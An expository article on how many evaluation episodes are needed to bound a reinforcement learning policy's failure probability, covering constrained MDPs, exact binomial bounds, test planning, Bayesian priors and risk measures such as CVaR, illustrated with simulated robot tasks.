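# What a limited number of evaluation episodes can and cannot guarantee about the safety of a reinforcement learning policy

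## Safe reinforcement learning and what a statistical guarantee says

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of a policy, from a starting condition to an end or a time limit. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep the agent from doing damage, either while it learns or after it is deployed. Some of this research leads to claims like "this policy is safe with 99% confidence", based on a finite number of episodes. The meaning of such a claim depends on how "safe" and "confidence" are defined.

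A small mobile robot makes a convenient example. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later rebuilt and extended it in *Safety-Gymnasium*. In the Goal task, a robot drives to a target position, and when it arrives, a new target appears at random. The floor also has hazards, which are areas the robot can enter but is penalized for entering. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a simple version with eight randomly placed hazards and a robot that has two actuators, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Suppose that an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and that each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the episode's cost. The quickest way to the target often runs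 through a hazard, so earning reward faster can make the robot less safe.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Training a policy on the reward minus the cost requires choosing how heavily to weight the cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this approach on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. The robot incurred massive costs with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

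The usual alternative keeps the two numbers apart and puts a limit on the cost. Its formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the present state and action are known. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit d, the safety budget. The expected cost of a policy π is

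J_C(π) = E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ]

where C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, and γ is a discount factor that, if it is below 1, makes later costs count for less. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. With γ = 1, the robot's J_C is just the average number of steps per episode that it spends in hazards. *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on safe learning from rewards alone, set the limit for the constrained algorithms in its comparison at 25, following Ray and colleagues.

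This limit applies to an average. A robot that avoids hazards in 39 of 40 episodes but spends all 1,000 steps of the other episode in one exactly meets a budget of 25. Assessing the risk in a single run requires the failure probability p, the true chance that an episode counts as a failure when its starting conditions and random events come from the test distribution. The value of p depends on how the evaluator defines failure. Here, the robot fails if it enters any hazard during an episode. *ROSARL* used a stricter definition, under which the robot also failed if it needed more than 1,000 steps to reach the goal.

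### Three kinds of method under one name

Most algorithms for constrained problems train towards the limit. The Lagrangian ones put a price ν on cost and have the agent maximise reward minus ν times cost. After each round of training the price moves:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d))

with α a small learning rate. If the average cost is over budget the price goes up, and if it is under budget the price comes down. The price reacts to violations that have already happened, which is why, as Achiam and colleagues point out, the intermediate policies carry no guarantee of meeting the constraint. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run, and the price that the constraint now required rose faster than the algorithm could follow. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different correction, still lists overshooting and oscillation around the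 limit as weaknesses of standard Lagrangian updates.

Constrained policy optimization, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed, restricts how far the policy may move in one update and works out the price afresh each time. It comes with a theorem, by which the expected cost after an update is at most

d + √(2κ) · γ · A / (1 − γ)²

where κ is the size of the permitted step and A is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old one. Put in γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, and the extra term comes to about 1,400 times A. But if no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in any case, so the theorem is empty once A passes 0.07 or so. The working algorithm also departs from the theorem, since it replaces true costs and gradients by estimates from sampled episodes. Achiam and colleagues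 say openly that it can take a bad step and land on a policy that violates the limit, and they add a recovery step for that case.

The method did well in their experiments, and on the simpler tasks the average cost settled almost exactly on the limit d. That makes the policy hard to evaluate, because a policy whose true average cost equals d will show a sample average above d roughly half the time. Training of this kind produces good candidate policies, but it does not by itself establish, for a given number of episodes, how likely the finished policy is to be over the limit.

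Such a statement comes from methods that accept a policy only after a safety test. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for situations where a policy is already in use, such as doctors' current treatment for a disease. His algorithms propose a new policy, compute a confidence bound on its performance from data, and switch to it only if the bound clears the required level. This guarantee is modest, so it requires much less data than a guarantee of near-optimality. Thomas cites an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal policy but needs about 10¹⁷ time steps in a small grid world, where his own methods find a high-confidence improvement after about 10³.

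Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, put the requirement in a general form:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns given D, and g is a user-chosen measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. They tried it on insulin dosing in a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy was unacceptable if it made dangerously low blood sugar more common than the initial treatment did. Over 200 trials their algorithm never returned such a policy, and it was able to improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm whose reward function penalised low blood sugar still often made it more common. In both works the test is part of a learning algorithm, but an evaluator can equally well run it once on a finished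 policy from elsewhere.

Other methods aim for safety during learning, but they require assumptions about the dynamics, i.e. how the surroundings respond to actions. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, keep the long-run average cost of every policy the agent executes within its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, but their algorithm requires the transition probabilities in advance and a safe baseline policy to start from. They have in mind something like a Mars rover, whose engineers can model how it moves but do not know which ground is dangerous. Such a model is often unavailable, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list the reliance on known or well-approximated dynamics among the field's open problems. A safety test on sampled episodes does not need a model,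 and it has become a natural choice for neural-network policies in complicated surroundings.

### The two probabilities in the guarantee

For a finished policy, the guarantee from a safety test has this form:

with probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluation data, p ≤ ε.

The evaluator chooses a tolerance ε, which is the largest failure probability they will accept, and a confidence level 1 − δ. They run the policy for n episodes, record which ones fail, and use the record to compute an upper bound U on the true failure probability p. The formula for U ensures that U falls below p in at most a fraction δ of evaluations. The policy passes the safety test if U ≤ ε. The certificate then states that p ≤ ε with confidence 1 − δ, along with the failure definition and test distribution used.

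Suppose the policy is unacceptable, so p > ε. The test can accept it only if U ≤ ε < p. This requires the bound U to be below the true value p, which happens with probability at most δ. A test with δ = 0.01 therefore accepts an unacceptable policy at most one time in a hundred. The displayed sentence is shorthand for this guarantee.

So δ is an error rate of the procedure, and one can measure it by simulation when the true value is known. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* for lower bounds on an average, which are the bounds one needs when high values are good. They drew samples from a skewed distribution with a known mean, computed a 95% lower bound on that mean, and counted how often the bound exceeded the mean in 100,000 trials. A bound from a concentration inequality, which makes no approximation, never exceeded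 the mean. A bound from Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed, had an error rate below 5% with few samples, and the rate approached 5% as the number of samples grew. A bootstrap bound, which estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data, had an error rate that stayed around 5%. Theocharous and colleagues call only the concentration bound "safe". They call the t-test and the bootstrap "semi-safe" because both can err more often than δ allows, so a certificate that uses either has only an approximate confidence level.

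How often the robot will drive into a hazard depends on p, and the certificate only limits p to at most ε. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the evaluator is 99% confident, but the certificate still allows an average of 50 failures in every 1,000 future episodes. With δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.001, the evaluator is only 90% confident, but if the bound holds, the robot fails on average at most once in 1,000 episodes. So "99% confident" does not mean "99% safe". Even 99% safety is low for a machine that runs all day, because at p = 0.01 the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent episodes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

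ε also cannot be zero. Thomas and colleagues consider it impossible in general to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. Marzari and colleagues similarly say that empirical validation alone cannot rule out failures of neural-network policies under rare conditions.

The 99% refers to the random draw of evaluation episodes, not to the probability that this particular policy is safe. The policy's failure probability p is fixed, though unknown, and either meets the tolerance or does not. How far one should trust a passed test also depends on what sort of policies people submit. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 policies from different developers, each once and on fresh episodes, with δ = 0.01. Of these, 990 have failure probabilities just above ε and 10 are comfortably below it. The test may then pass about 10 of the 990 bad policies. If it also passes 8 of the 10 good ones, more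 than half of the certified policies are unacceptable, even though the procedure has kept to its error rate.

These numbers are deliberately harsh, since a test will rarely pass a policy whose failure probability is far above the tolerance. Still, a probability for one particular policy requires a prior distribution, which describes how likely the various values of p were before the test. Bayesian methods can then compute the probability, which depends on the prior.

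### Conditions for the guarantee

The bound on p follows from the data only if four conditions hold. The mathematics does not guarantee these conditions, so the evaluator has to ensure them separately.

The guarantee holds only if the policy stays fixed. If a developer retrains or adjusts the network after the test, the episodes come from a policy that is no longer in use.

The episodes have to be independent draws from one distribution. If they share a common cause, such as a single layout of eight hazards used in every run when the layout should vary, then n episodes carry less information than the formula assumes, and the real error rate can be well above δ. The distribution also has to remain the one of interest. Thomas gives the example of a robot that has worn since the data were collected. Its dynamics may have changed, and his guarantees do not account for that. He adds that some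 assumption that the future will resemble the past is common across machine learning.

The failure signal has to record every kind of harm that matters, because even a correct bound covers only the failures that the signal records. Under the definition used above, an episode in which a robot pins someone against a wall outside every hazard zone counts as a success. Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude from their framework any undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

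The evaluator has to settle the analysis before the test, including the number of episodes, the failure definition, the formula for the bound, and the values of δ and ε. If any of these choices depends on the results, the policy has more chances to pass by luck, and δ no longer limits the error rate. Even specialists can easily make this mistake. One algorithm in Thomas's dissertation reuses test episodes that had already influenced which policy was tested, and he likens this to choosing a hypothesis from an experiment's data and then testing it on the same data.

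## How many episodes it takes to bound a failure probability

Once the evaluator has fixed the failure definition, every episode either passes or fails. If the episodes are independent draws from one distribution, each fails with the same probability p, and the number of failures k in n episodes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The calculation uses nothing else about the policy, so a large neural network needs no more episodes than a lookup table, and the evaluator does not have to inspect either one. *CORE-RL* (Santhosh, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to test policies that a vendor delivers only as a sealed program or a remote service. It keeps the episodes independent by resetting the simulator before each one and drawing a new starting state and new noise.

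### When no episode fails

Suppose the robot drives n episodes and never enters a hazard. It avoids failure in one episode with probability 1 − p, so it produces a clean record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more luck the robot needed. The upper bound U is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has dropped to δ:

(1 − U)ⁿ = δ, and therefore U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the failure probability were above U, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than δ. With 100 failure-free episodes and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), U = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295. The evaluator can rule out a failure probability of 3% but not 2%, because a robot that fails in 2% of episodes still has about a 13% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure.

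At 95% confidence, U is about 3/n when U is small, a result known as the "rule of three". Taking logarithms of (1 − U)^n = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − U) is close to −U for small U. The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 patients and urge surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

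Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a standard example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk is at most 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. This result hardly helps a doctor choose between the two, because an agent as risky as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time.

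The rule of three is slightly conservative. For 10 episodes it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact value for three or more trials. But this approximation is usually slightly below the exact value, so the exact formula is better for a certificate and is hardly more work.

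Solving the formula for n gives the minimum number of clean episodes needed for a tolerance ε, which is ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

| Tolerance ε | 90% confidence | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 0.000001 | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |

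If an episode takes a minute on a real robot, the 299 episodes for ε = 0.01 take about five hours. Bounding the failure probability at one in a million would take 5.7 years of continuous running without a failure. That many episodes is usually feasible only in a fast simulator. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers commonly use fewer than 50 runs to evaluate robot policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Even 50 runs without a failure would only bound the failure probability at 5.8% with 95% confidence.

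The two probabilities in the certificate have very different prices. For small ε the required number is close to

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

so δ enters only through its logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the permitted error rate fifty times smaller and takes 2.3 times as many episodes. Making ε fifty times smaller takes fifty times as many. An evaluator who wants an impressive number can therefore get one cheaply: 1,375 clean episodes support the statement that p ≤ 0.01 with 99.9999% confidence. That is fewer than half the episodes needed to show p ≤ 0.001 at an ordinary 95%.

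### When some episodes fail

For k failures the reasoning is the same, except that the evaluator now asks how likely it would be to see k failures *or fewer*. That probability is a sum of binomial terms:

P(X ≤ k; p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k

where X is the number of failures in n episodes and C(n, j) counts the ways to choose which j of the n episodes fail. The sum shrinks as p grows, since a worse policy is less likely to fail so seldom. The upper bound U is the value of p at which it equals δ. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, introduced this construction and published charts for reading off the limits and for planning the size of a sample.

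The bound falls below the true failure probability p with probability less than δ. It does so only if the observed number of failures k is so small that, for a policy with failure probability p, the chance of k or fewer failures is under δ. Let K be the largest such k. Every record that puts the bound below p has K or fewer failures, so the total probability of these records is under δ. The argument uses no approximation and holds for every n and every p.

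U is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any spreadsheet can compute. When k = 0, U equals 1 − δ^(1/n). One failure in 100 episodes raises the 95% bound from 2.95% to 4.66%.

Statistical software usually returns a two-sided interval, which allocates half of δ to a lower limit that is irrelevant to a safety test. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore a 97.5% bound. With no failures, it is about 3.7/n, so an evaluator who uses it needs 368 failure-free episodes for ε = 0.01, when 299 would be enough with a one-sided 95% bound.

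Santhosh and colleagues tabulate how many episodes it takes to certify ε = 0.05 at 90% confidence for different numbers of failures:

| Failures k | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The first failure adds 32 episodes to the number required. Between 50 and 100 failures, each additional failure adds only about 21, and this increment keeps falling towards 1/ε = 20, the average number of episodes between failures for a policy exactly at the tolerance ε. Certification takes many episodes when the policy's true failure rate p is close to ε. If p is 4.4%, the evaluator will need thousands of episodes, and if p is 5%, no number of episodes will reliably get the policy certified.

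In *CORE-RL*, Santhosh and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 episodes in Safety-Gymnasium and counted an episode as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if its cost exceeded a budget of 100. In the Goal task, a policy trained with a Lagrangian method failed in 2.87% of episodes. The upper bound on its failure probability was 3.28%, below the tolerance of ε = 0.05, so it passed. A policy trained the same way for a car-like robot failed in 4.60% of episodes, but it did not pass because its upper bound was 5.10%. That bound includes a correction for testing the policy under nine noise settings. Without the correction, the same count gives a bound of about 4.9% at 90% confidence, and the policy would have passed.

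Based on their table, they advise that an evaluator need not commit to 10,000 episodes in advance and can add more as long as a certificate still looks feasible. The bounds in the table do not hold under this procedure. Suppose an evaluator at 95% confidence runs 299 episodes for ε = 0.01 and passes the policy if there are no failures. If there is exactly one, the evaluator continues to 473 episodes, the number required when one failure is allowed, and passes the policy if there are no more. A policy with p = 0.01 then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension raises that probability. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that an interval built for a fixed number of samples loses its guarantee if the data determine when to stop.

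### The chance that a good policy passes

The parameter δ limits only the probability of accepting a policy that is too dangerous. The evaluator can also reject a policy that is safe enough, and this error is common in small tests.

A test with 299 episodes and no failures allowed certifies p ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence. A policy with p = 0.001, ten times better than required, passes with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%. One with p = 0.005, twice as good as required, passes only 22% of the time. To pass with 90% probability, a policy needs p ≤ 0.00035, about 28 times better than the tolerance. This factor is roughly the same for every small tolerance ε, because the required n is roughly proportional to 1/ε and the chance of seeing no failures depends almost entirely on np. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is bad.

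Allowing some failures helps, provided that the evaluator fixes the number beforehand and runs more episodes to pay for it. A plan then consists of two numbers, the episodes n and the allowed failures c, and has to satisfy two conditions:

P(X ≤ c; ε) ≤ δ and P(X ≤ c; p₁) ≥ 1 − β

Here p₁ is the failure probability of a policy that the evaluator would be sorry to turn away, and β is the accepted chance of turning it away. The evaluator starts with c = 0, finds the smallest n that satisfies the first condition, checks the second, and raises c by one until both hold. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence the search produces these plans:

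| Allowed failures c | Episodes n | Passes if p = 0.001 | Passes if p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |
| 12 | 1,941 | over 99.9% | 82% |

If the developer expects p to be around 0.001, 473 episodes are a sensible choice. If p is more likely to be around 0.005, an evaluator who wants the policy to have at least an 80% chance of passing needs more than six times the minimum number of episodes. A pass under any of the five plans establishes the same bound, p ≤ 0.01 with 95% confidence, so the extra episodes only improve the policy's chance of passing.

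An episode count between two rows of the table gives a policy a lower chance of passing than the smaller row does. With 472 episodes the evaluator still cannot allow a failure, so the policy with p = 0.001 passes only 62% of the time, less often than with 299. With 473 episodes the evaluator can allow one failure, and the chance rises to 92%. An evaluator who has time for 400 episodes and cares only about this certificate should run only 299.

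This calculation requires a guess at p₁, which may come from training logs or a small pilot run. A bad guess doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the first condition holds for any p₁. It only wastes episodes or gives a good policy a low chance of passing. Pilot episodes must not count towards the test if their results influenced the plan.

### Why the textbook margin of error fails

Most people who have taken a statistics course learned a different formula. The Wald interval takes the observed failure rate p̂ = k/n and adds a margin on both sides:

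p̂ ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It treats p̂ as normally distributed, with a spread estimated from the data. If no episode has failed, p̂ is zero, the estimated spread is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. The evaluator would have to conclude that the policy never fails, after 299 clean episodes or after one, and at any confidence level. For the policy with p = 0.001 this would happen in 74% of all 299-episode evaluations, and the conclusion would be wrong each time.

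The problem remains even when the data contain a failure or two. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the interval's coverage, i.e. how often it contains the true p. For p = 0.005 and a nominal level of 95%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then falls to 79.2% at n = 592. It recovers to 94.8% by n = 953 and drops to 85.2% at n = 954.

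The first drop comes from evaluations in which exactly one episode fails, about 15% of the total. The upper end of their interval is about 2.96/n, which is just above the true failure probability of 0.005 at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592. At n = 592, all of these intervals therefore lie entirely below the true probability, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety test.

Textbooks usually add a condition, such as that np should be at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues collected these conditions from eleven popular texts and found them of little use. The evaluator cannot check np without knowing p, and even where np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, the lowest coverage of the 95% interval tends to a limit of no more than 87.5% as n grows. For any fixed n, the coverage goes to zero as p does, so the formula is least reliable for policies that rarely fail.

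"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" also criticizes the Clopper–Pearson interval. Because k must be a whole number, the interval's coverage is often well above the nominal level, and the paper calls it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that coverage never fall below that level. For samples of 40 or fewer, it recommends the Wilson interval, which uses a better estimate of the spread, or the Jeffreys interval, which comes from a Bayesian calculation. At a nominal level of 95%, both have coverage close to 95% when averaged over all values of p, but the Wilson interval's coverage can drop to about 84% when p is near zero.

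A safety certificate requires the stated confidence level, so the exception applies. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) mentions that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals for this reason, and describes the choice between exact and approximate methods as a trade-off. In a planned test, the exact method is only slightly conservative. With 299 episodes and no failures allowed, a policy with p = 0.01 passes 4.95% of the time, just under the permitted 5%.

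In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reach a similar conclusion for statistical model checking, which estimates a system's behaviour from simulated runs. They reject the Wald and uncorrected Wilson intervals because neither maintains its stated coverage for every p. They find that, among methods that do, Clopper–Pearson gives the narrowest intervals when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1.

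Much of that field has used Hoeffding's inequality, which works for the average of any bounded quantity, such as an episode's cost. Because it is so general, it requires far more episodes than necessary for pass-or-fail data. With no failures, its upper bound on the failure probability is √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ), so certifying ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 14,979 episodes, fifty times the 299 that the binomial calculation requires.

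Vincent and colleagues revive a bound that is slightly tighter than Clopper–Pearson. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This smooths out the jumps between whole numbers, so the bound has exactly the stated confidence and is as tight as any bound with that confidence can be. The gain is largest when there are few episodes. But two evaluators with identical records can report different bounds, and one may certify the policy while the other does not. For a certificate that other people have to accept, Clopper–Pearson seems the better choice, even though it needs a few more episodes.

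### What a prior can replace

All of these bounds use only the test episodes. Bayesian methods let an evaluator also use other knowledge, for instance that a similar policy has rarely failed, by putting a prior distribution on p. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, because it is easy to update. After k failures in n episodes, the parameters become a + k and b + n − k. Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b trials.

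The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/(n + 1). The prior therefore has the same effect as one extra clean episode, and 298 clean episodes are enough for ε = 0.01. This bound is close to the earlier one, but here 95% is the probability that this particular policy's p is below the bound, and that probability depends on the prior.

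A larger b lowers the bound further. With a = 1, the bound is about 3/(n + b), so the prior counts as b clean episodes. To certify ε = 0.001 with only 299 episodes instead of the 2,995 in the table, an evaluator would need b = 2,696. But someone with that prior was already 95% sure that p was below about 0.0011 before the first episode, so the test adds very little, and anyone who doubts the prior has no reason to accept the certificate.

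The prior's contribution can be hard to see. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with an average risk equal to the old agent's 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits these judgements, and they count it as equivalent to data from only 28 patients. Yet after the 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three value. The bound is this low because the tiny a concentrates probability near zero. Before any patient has received the agent, the prior gives about an 80% chance that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a judgement nobody stated when choosing it.

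Priors that statisticians call noninformative give different bounds when there are no failures, so they do not settle which bound to use. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 0.5, gives a 95% bound of roughly 1.9/n, where the uniform prior gives 3/n. Winkler and colleagues show that as a and b shrink towards zero together, the bound approaches zero, whatever the number of trials. The Jeffreys bound would also give too high an error rate if used as a safety test. If p is just above 1.9/n, the test should accept the policy at most 5% of the time, but it accepts it almost 15% of the time, because that is how often all n episodes are free of failures.

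Winkler and colleagues conclude that one should choose an informative prior openly and report the whole posterior distribution. Their example against using the cautious bound is the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice gives 5.3%, so the "conservative" bound made the disease look less likely than it was.

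An operator who is choosing between two policies or budgeting for repairs needs a best estimate of the failure rate, and should not use an upper bound in its place. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after 299 episodes without a failure is 1/301, about a third of the upper bound. But an evaluator who issues a certificate has to convince people who may not share that prior. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals in their general setting because they see no way to justify a prior there, though they accept them where the prior is known.

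The best-founded priors come from episodes already run. Suppose an earlier version of the policy completed 1,000 clean episodes on the same test distribution. If they count in full, b is 1,000 and the new version needs 1,995 clean episodes to reach ε = 0.001 at 95% confidence. If the evaluator thinks the update could have changed the robot's behaviour and counts each old episode as a tenth of a new one, b is 100 and the new version needs 2,895. No formula gives the right discount, so the certificate should state the one the evaluator used.

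## How the choice of safety measure changes the guarantee

Counting failures treats all failures alike. A robot that touches a hazard for one step and a robot that stays in one for 1,000 steps each add one to k. When the size of the damage matters, the evaluator must choose which feature of the cost to bound. This choice affects what the certificate means and how many episodes it requires.

Suppose the cost of an episode is the damage a delivery robot causes, in dollars. A steady robot scuffs its wheels in every episode, which costs $25 each time. An erratic robot causes no damage in 99% of episodes and $2,500 of damage in the remaining 1%. Both have an expected cost of $25 per episode, so both meet a $25 limit on average cost.

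### Four measures of the same episodes

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) gives bounds for expected cost, exceedance probability, quantiles and conditional value at risk (CVaR). The exceedance probability is the chance that an episode's cost is above a budget d. The 95% quantile is the smallest cost that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. Quantiles and CVaR are common in finance, where the quantile is called value at risk.

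| Measure | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25 | 25 |
| Probability of exceeding d = 100 | 0% | 1% |
| 95% quantile | 25 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 25 | 2,500 |

Expected cost is the right measure for a company that pays the repair bills of a large fleet, since 10,000 deliveries cost about 250,000 with either robot. It is a poor measure for someone who lives on the erratic robot's route. An average puts only a weak limit on how often large costs occur. If costs are never negative and average 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 25.

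The erratic robot ranks better on the 95% quantile, because all of its damage falls in the worst 5% of episodes, which this quantile leaves out. Its quantile would still be 0 if each accident cost 2.5 million. The exceedance probability counts the accidents but not how far they go over the budget d, and which robot ranks better depends on d. With d = 20, the steady robot exceeds the budget in every episode and the erratic robot in only 1% of them.

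CVaR depends on both the frequency and the size of accidents. At the 5% level, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Here, those are the 1% of all episodes that cost 2,500 and another 4% that cost nothing, so CVaR is 500. CVaR is never below the expected cost or the corresponding quantile, so a certificate that it is at most d also limits the expected cost to d and the probability of exceeding d to α. This is the strongest of the four claims and usually requires the most episodes.

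The binomial calculation covers both the exceedance probability and the quantile, because the 99% quantile is at most d exactly when at most 1% of episodes have a cost above d. To bound the quantile, the evaluator sorts the n observed costs and uses one of the largest. With 299 episodes, the largest cost is a 95% upper bound on the 99% quantile. With 473 episodes, the second-largest cost is such a bound, and with 628, the third-largest is. These are the same episode counts as in the plans that allowed zero, one and two failures because, for example, the second-largest cost is at most d exactly when no more than one episode has a cost above d. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager trace this rule back to 1945 and suspect that many practitioners do not know it.

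To bound an exceedance probability, the evaluator fixes d before seeing the data. To bound a quantile, they fix the probability instead and the data determine an amount, which a customer can compare with the loss they can tolerate. An evaluator who wants to choose both after seeing the data needs a bound on the whole distribution at once. Vincent and colleagues recommend this for policies that imitate human demonstrations, since a policy with a good average can still have a long tail of bad runs. The standard tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and they use a tighter version of it. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the standard version limits the chance of exceeding d to the observed share plus 1.2 percentage points, for every d at once. Showing with this version that the chance is at most 1% takes 14,979 episodes without an exceedance, compared with 299 when d is fixed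 beforehand.

### Bounds on an average

An average is harder to bound than a proportion because one episode can change it by a large amount. Hoeffding's inequality deals with this by using the range of possible outcomes. If every episode's cost lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected cost ≤ sample average + (b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The second term, the margin, depends on the limits a and b but not on the observed costs, so it is the same however much the policy's costs vary. Doubling the range doubles the margin, and returning the margin to its original size then takes four times as many episodes. For a robot whose cost can reach 1,000, a sample average of 20 certifies a budget of 25 only if the margin is at most 5, which takes 59,915 episodes at 95% confidence. If the cost could reach 2,500, it would take 374,467 episodes.

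The evaluator has to set the range from the task rather than from the largest cost observed in the test, because the range must include costs that the test missed. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and each step has a cost of at most 1, then b = 1,000 for any policy.

An empirical Bernstein bound uses the data to reduce the margin. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved the version that most people now use. For costs between 0 and b it is

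expected cost ≤ sample average + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance. The range b now appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains why δ has become δ/2: the bound can err in its estimate of the variance or in its estimate of the average, and each gets half of the permitted error.

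Suppose that an episode's cost can never exceed 2,500 and that 10,000 episodes of each delivery robot average exactly 25. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 55.6 for both robots. The empirical Bernstein bound is 27.2 for the steady robot and 33.9 for the erratic one. But at 95% confidence with 51 or fewer episodes, the empirical Bernstein bound is looser than Hoeffding's even if every episode costs the same, because its last term alone is larger than Hoeffding's whole margin.

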